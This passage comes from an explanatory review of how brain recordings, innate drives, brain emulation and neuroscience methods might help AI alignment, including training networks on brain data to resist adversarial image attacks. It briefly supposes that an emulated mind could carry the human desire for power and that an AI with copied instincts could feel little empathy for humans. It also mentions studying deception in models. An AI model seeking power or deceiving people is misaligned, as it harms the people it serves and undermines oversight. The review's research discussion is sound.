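| Exchange analysis methods | No new brain data | Yes | Not needed | Not needed |

### Training AI on brain recordings

Researchers can change a photograph of a chihuahua so slightly that nobody notices, yet an image classifier will confidently call it a microwave. Similar *adversarial attacks* work on language models and on programs that play Go better than any human. People are much harder to fool this way, so several teams have tried to pass some of that robustness on to artificial networks. They train a network to minimise

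total error = classification error + β × mismatch with the brain

where β sets how much the brain data count. Units and neurons don't pair up one to one, so a common measure of mismatch compares pairs of images instead. If two images produce similar activity in the brain, they should also produce similar activations in the network.

Mineault and colleagues collected results from four studies, which compared networks with and without help from brain data.

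| Recordings | Use of the recordings | Test | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 8,000 neurons, mouse V1 | Matching the brain's responses | Random noise | 12.9 to 22.5 |
| 458 neurons, macaque V1 | Predicting the neurons as a second task | Distorted images | 9.0 |
| 188 neurons, macaque inferotemporal cortex | Matching the brain's responses | Adversarial attacks | 9.6 to 20.9 |
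| 102 neurons, macaque V1 | Building a first stage that imitates V1 | Strong adversarial attacks | 18.1 to 37.1 |

The largest gain came from the smallest set of neurons. The tests and methods differed, so this doesn't prove that fewer neurons are better, but these results don't suggest that a shortage of neurons is the main obstacle.

A bigger problem is that most of these studies compared their networks with ordinary ones that had no defence. The standard defence, *adversarial training*, adds attacked images to the training data. Mineault and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation that used a robust artificial network in place of a brain. On their smallest training set, a new network classified 45 per cent of attacked inputs correctly after ordinary training, 62 per cent when it was also trained to match the robust network's activity, and 68 per cent after adversarial training.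 Combining the two methods improved on adversarial training alone by at most about one percentage point. That gain is still useful, because achieving it through adversarial training alone can take about twice as much computation.

Noise could eliminate this benefit. When the team added random errors to the robust network's activity in a second simulation, the gain from matching it shrank and eventually disappeared. A digital twin could help because it predicts a neuron's typical response without the random variation. Mineault and colleagues estimated how much recording a twin needs to explain 80 per cent of the predictable variation in a neuron's responses, mostly to natural images. Their estimates were about 3 hours for macaque V1, 8 for mouse V1 and 26 for V4, a higher visual area in macaques. A single Neuropixels session lasts three or four hours at most, so V4 would require implanted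 probes or several days of imaging.

More neurons would mainly improve the twin's shared core, and only slowly. In the team's model, the odds p/(1 − p), where p is the share of variation explained, grow as a power of the amount of data. In recordings from mouse V1, the exponent was about 7.5 times smaller for the core than for the part of the model that fits a single neuron. If doubling the data improves the fit to one neuron by some amount, the same improvement in the core would take about 2^7.5, or 180, times as much data, including data from other neurons and other animals.

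Newer work gives better evidence that the content of the recordings matters. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) describes networks trained to match activity from seven areas of the human visual system. These networks resisted adversarial attacks better than ordinary networks and networks trained to match random signals or brain activity evoked by the wrong images. Matching higher visual areas helped more than matching V1.

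But a model can predict brain activity well and still be fragile. In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025), tiny, carefully chosen changes to an image strongly changed standard models' predictions of brain responses. Adversarially trained models were about equally accurate but much more stable.

It is also unclear whether robust networks resemble brains more closely. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) reports that robust versions of CLIP, a network that links images with text, matched human brain scans better than the standard version. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine robust networks with neurons in the macaque visual system and found that adversarial training made the networks less like the monkeys' brains. The answer may depend on how similarity is measured. A study of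 118 vision models reached this conclusion, according to *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026), which itself links similarity to the early visual cortex with resistance to manipulative users.

Better measures may therefore be more useful than recording more neurons. Scores on Brain-Score, a public ranking of models by how well they predict brain activity and behaviour, had barely improved in six years when Mineault and colleagues checked. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) points out that standard benchmarks can't distinguish between models with equal scores, and proposes also testing whether a model reproduces the pattern of similarities between brain regions.

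Most alignment problems concern decisions rather than images, and there is much less evidence that brain data helps with decisions. Mineault and colleagues cite an attempt to train language models on brain scans of people making moral decisions, which showed no benefit, possibly because there was too little data. Training speech models on scans of people listening to stories improved the models' speech recognition, but this has no direct bearing on safety.

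Asking people what they think may also be cheaper than scanning them. Speech conveys about 39 bits a second, while the best text decoding from fMRI, which tracks blood flow, yields about 7, and electrodes in the cortex yield 7 to 13. Brain data could still be worth collecting when people can't or won't report what researchers want to know, such as an unstated motive. Mineault and colleagues suggest scanning a few people for tens or hundreds of hours each, because long recordings make it easier to separate signal from noise.

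### Copying the brain's innate drives

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the most useful thing to learn about the brain is where its goals come from. He divides the brain into two subsystems. The *learning subsystem*, mainly the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, begins with little useful knowledge and learns throughout life. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives and supplies the signals that train the learning subsystem.

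Adam Marblestone, who led the 2013 study of the physical limits on recording, defends this theory in Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience*. One of his examples is the shame of making a mistake in front of a scientist one admires. The hypothalamus does not represent scientists, so something has to connect the learned concept to the innate reaction. Byrnes proposes that circuits called Thought Assessors do this. Each one learns to predict a particular reaction of the steering subsystem, such as crying, from activity in the learning subsystem. Inputs that improve the prediction stay connected, and the others weaken. After enough experience, a learned concept can trigger the innate reaction.

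If the theory is right, developers could try to give an AI the drives behind compassion and leave out those behind aggression, but they would first need to know how the circuits behind such drives work. Researchers have found some of these circuits in mice, including groups of hypothalamic neurons involved in loneliness and mating. Scientific American describes a brain-wide circuit for parenting, centred on hypothalamic neurons that produce the signalling molecule galanin. Marblestone also cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found that a disproportionate share of mouse brain cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if those regions contained many specialised innate circuits, but it is only indirect evidence for Thought Assessors.

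More wiring maps could help a great deal by showing which parts of the cortex send signals to dopamine neurons, and so where learned rewards might originate. Flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which suggests that even a small brain uses many separate training signals.

Recordings from the right neurons would help too. Many dopamine neurons seem to signal a *prediction error*, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected:

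δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward, V is the total future reward the animal expects, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If researchers could measure δ and estimate V, they could work out the reward:

r = δ + V(now) − γV(next)

Mineault and colleagues suggest this approach, but warn that dopamine neurons carry several kinds of signal. Rewards also change with an animal's needs, age and social setting. Water, for example, is very rewarding to a thirsty animal but may be unpleasant to one that has had enough.

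The theory may not apply to the AI systems that companies are building. Byrnes expects general AI to have a learner and a built-in steering system, as the brain does, and doubts that language models will become general AI. Marblestone concedes that if they do, the theory "doesn't have much to tell us about AI safety". Language models are improving rapidly, so this is a serious concern. Even then, developers might benefit from knowing which rewards produce kindness in people, because they also use rewards to train language models.

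Instincts copied from humans could also fail to have the same effect in an AI. People tend to feel less empathy for animals that are less like humans, and an AI with the same instinct might feel little empathy for us because we are unlike it.

Byrnes calls his latest account, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), a sketch. Marblestone thinks testing the theory properly would require very large brain-mapping projects and probably take more than a few years.

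### Emulating a human brain

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave three reasons why emulating a human brain might be a safer route to general AI. People have long experience of predicting human minds, the emulation might keep human values, and scanning a brain would take so much equipment that society could anticipate it. Mineault and colleagues find flaws in all three. A mind running much faster than ours may be hard to predict, human values include a desire for power, and early, crude emulations could speed up work on later ones. They reply that an emulation only has to be safer than the AI that companies would otherwise build.

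The shortage of brain data is the main obstacle to this proposal. At the fastest imaging rate Mineault and colleagues found, scanning a human brain within a decade would take about 50,000 electron microscopes. Measuring the electrical properties of every cell in the same brain is probably impossible, so researchers would have to measure a sample of cells and use machine learning to estimate the rest. Computing power is a smaller obstacle, because simulations with simplified neurons have already approached the size of a human brain.

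Some researchers hope to emulate some functions of human thought without copying every neuron. The Foresight Institute, which funds AI safety research, invites proposals for these "lo-fi" emulations. In one early example in animals, researchers built a virtual rat by training an artificial network to make a simulated body imitate the movements of real rats. The network's activations resembled activity in the real rats' brains.

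The danger is that such a model copies what people do but not why they do it. Zanichelli and colleagues compare this to a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. A true emulation would find the memory or report that it wasn't there. Supporters of cheaper emulations reply that brain recordings would constrain a model more than behavioural data alone. That is plausible, but nobody has shown that the extra constraint makes an AI safer.

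Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with small animals. This would make the larger project less risky, but an emulated worm would have no human values to pass on.

### Exchanging methods

Researchers can exchange methods of analysis without recording another neuron. Neuroscientists have long used *sparse coding*, which describes activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. AI researchers use a similar tool, the sparse autoencoder, to break down a model's activations:

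activations ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a pattern of activity across many units, and each f is its strength. Most of the strengths are zero for any given input, and the patterns tend to be easier to interpret than single units. In 2024 Anthropic found a pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge and increased its strength in a version of its model Claude, which then kept bringing conversations back to the bridge.

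He and colleagues want AI researchers to adopt neuroscience's levels of explanation as well. Researchers studying deception, for example, could ask what purpose it serves and what counts as a lie, what steps lead the model to deceive, or which units carry out those steps. He and colleagues think most work has focused on the units and neglected the purpose.

The strongest criticism is that these methods have not worked well enough in neuroscience itself. The Transmitter's *Trading places* cites mathematical results showing that, in the worst case, the number of experiments needed to fully explain a network grows exponentially with its size. A researcher could silence 2ⁿ different subsets of a network of n units, which is about 4 × 10⁵⁶ subsets for the 188 neurons in a worm's head. Changing part of a network can also alter a behaviour that the part is not responsible for, and a simplified description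 that fits the training data may fail on new data.

However, worst-case results don't rule out useful partial explanations, and artificial networks are a good place to test when a method gives misleading results. Mineault and colleagues raise the more practical doubt that AI researchers may already have adopted most of the useful ideas from neuroscience, and that many of the remaining tools deal with problems artificial networks don't have, such as noise and missing neurons.

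Neuroscience may have more to gain from AI research than alignment has from brain data. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know*, argue that only a few biological details shape the brain's algorithms, so cheap experiments on artificial networks could replace some animal research. Two of these details are that firing rates can't be negative and that activity uses energy. If two neurons have to represent two unrelated quantities under these constraints, the arrangement that uses the least energy often gives each neuron one quantity. This could explain why many real neurons are fairly easy to interpret, and the same constraints could make artificial networks easier to interpret too. Whittington and Dorrell acknowledge that their argument is far from proven, especially for vision.

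Digital twins also let neuroscientists use AI methods on a model of real neurons. But *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) found that a twin's accuracy doesn't fully reveal what it represents internally, so a discovery inside a twin is still a hypothesis to test in an animal.

### Olah's appeal at Cosyne

In 2026 Chris Olah asked neuroscientists for help with language models in a video keynote at Cosyne, a computational neuroscience conference that drew 1,366 people to Lisbon. The talk was not published, so this account relies on one attendee's blog post, *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays* (2026).

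According to the attendee, Olah argued that language models have neurons, as brains do, and are easier to study, so if researchers can't understand the models, they probably can't understand the brain either. He also said there were "two to three years" to influence AI's effect on the world.

The attendee didn't think the talk went over well. An openly hostile question drew applause, and people posted memes in the conference chat. The attendee agreed with Olah's technical arguments but thought he had misjudged his audience. Many researchers who were mainly interested in intelligence had already moved to AI, while those who stayed tended to want to understand brains and animals. One person's impression is weak evidence about more than a thousand people, but this explanation seems plausible.

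Olah asked for neuroscientists' skills, not their recordings, so his appeal doesn't conflict with the objection that brains are too poorly observed to guide alignment.

### Will better data arrive in time?

Mineault and colleagues estimated how fast the number of recorded neurons doubles and compared that rate with the growth in computing power used for AI.

| Quantity | Doubling time | Growth in 1 year | Growth in 3 years |
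|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded with electrodes, original trend | 7.4 years | 1.10 times | 1.32 times |
| The same, Stevenson's later estimate | 6 years | 1.12 times | 1.41 times |
| The same, estimate by Mineault and colleagues | 5.2 years | 1.14 times | 1.49 times |
| Neurons recorded by imaging | 1.6 years | 1.54 times | 3.7 times |
| Computing power for AI | 6 to 10 months | 2.3 to 4 times | 12 to 64 times |

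If the number of neurons recorded doubles every 6 to 7.4 years, it would grow by roughly a third to two fifths in three years. The average of 1,139 neurons from two of the latest mouse probes would rise to between 1,510 and 1,610. The estimate for imaging looks more promising, but the imaging record in mice has stayed at about one million neurons since 2021.

AI may change much faster than neural recording does. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, November 2026). If that is right, recordings will be only about a tenth larger by then. The forecast could easily be wrong, and a slowdown would give longer projects more time, but the forecast is still a good reason to start with research that doesn't depend on larger recordings.

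Several useful experiments meet that test. Researchers could test brain-trained vision networks against the best existing defences instead of undefended networks. They could also use existing probes to record animals' responses to adversarial images. Mineault and colleagues identify the lack of such recordings as an important gap. Work on innate drives can begin with the fly's wiring map and the circuits already known in mice, although the human versions would take much longer.

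More money could speed up recording. Mineault and colleagues think a concerted effort could cut the doubling time for electrodes to two years. Even then, the number of neurons recorded would grow from 1,139 to only about 3,200 in three years, which is fewer than one in 15,000 of a mouse's neurons.

AI could also speed up neuroscience. It has already made tracing neurons far cheaper, and could help design experiments or estimate properties that a wiring map leaves out. But it can't remove the slow physical steps. If AI made every step after imaging instantaneous, Wellcome's plan for mapping a whole mouse brain would still take about five years, down from between 14 and 22. Shortening it further would require more or faster microscopes.

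Experiments on artificial networks have no such delay, because AI researchers could run them as fast as their computers allow. Faster AI research would therefore probably help interpretability before it helped anyone record or map a brain.
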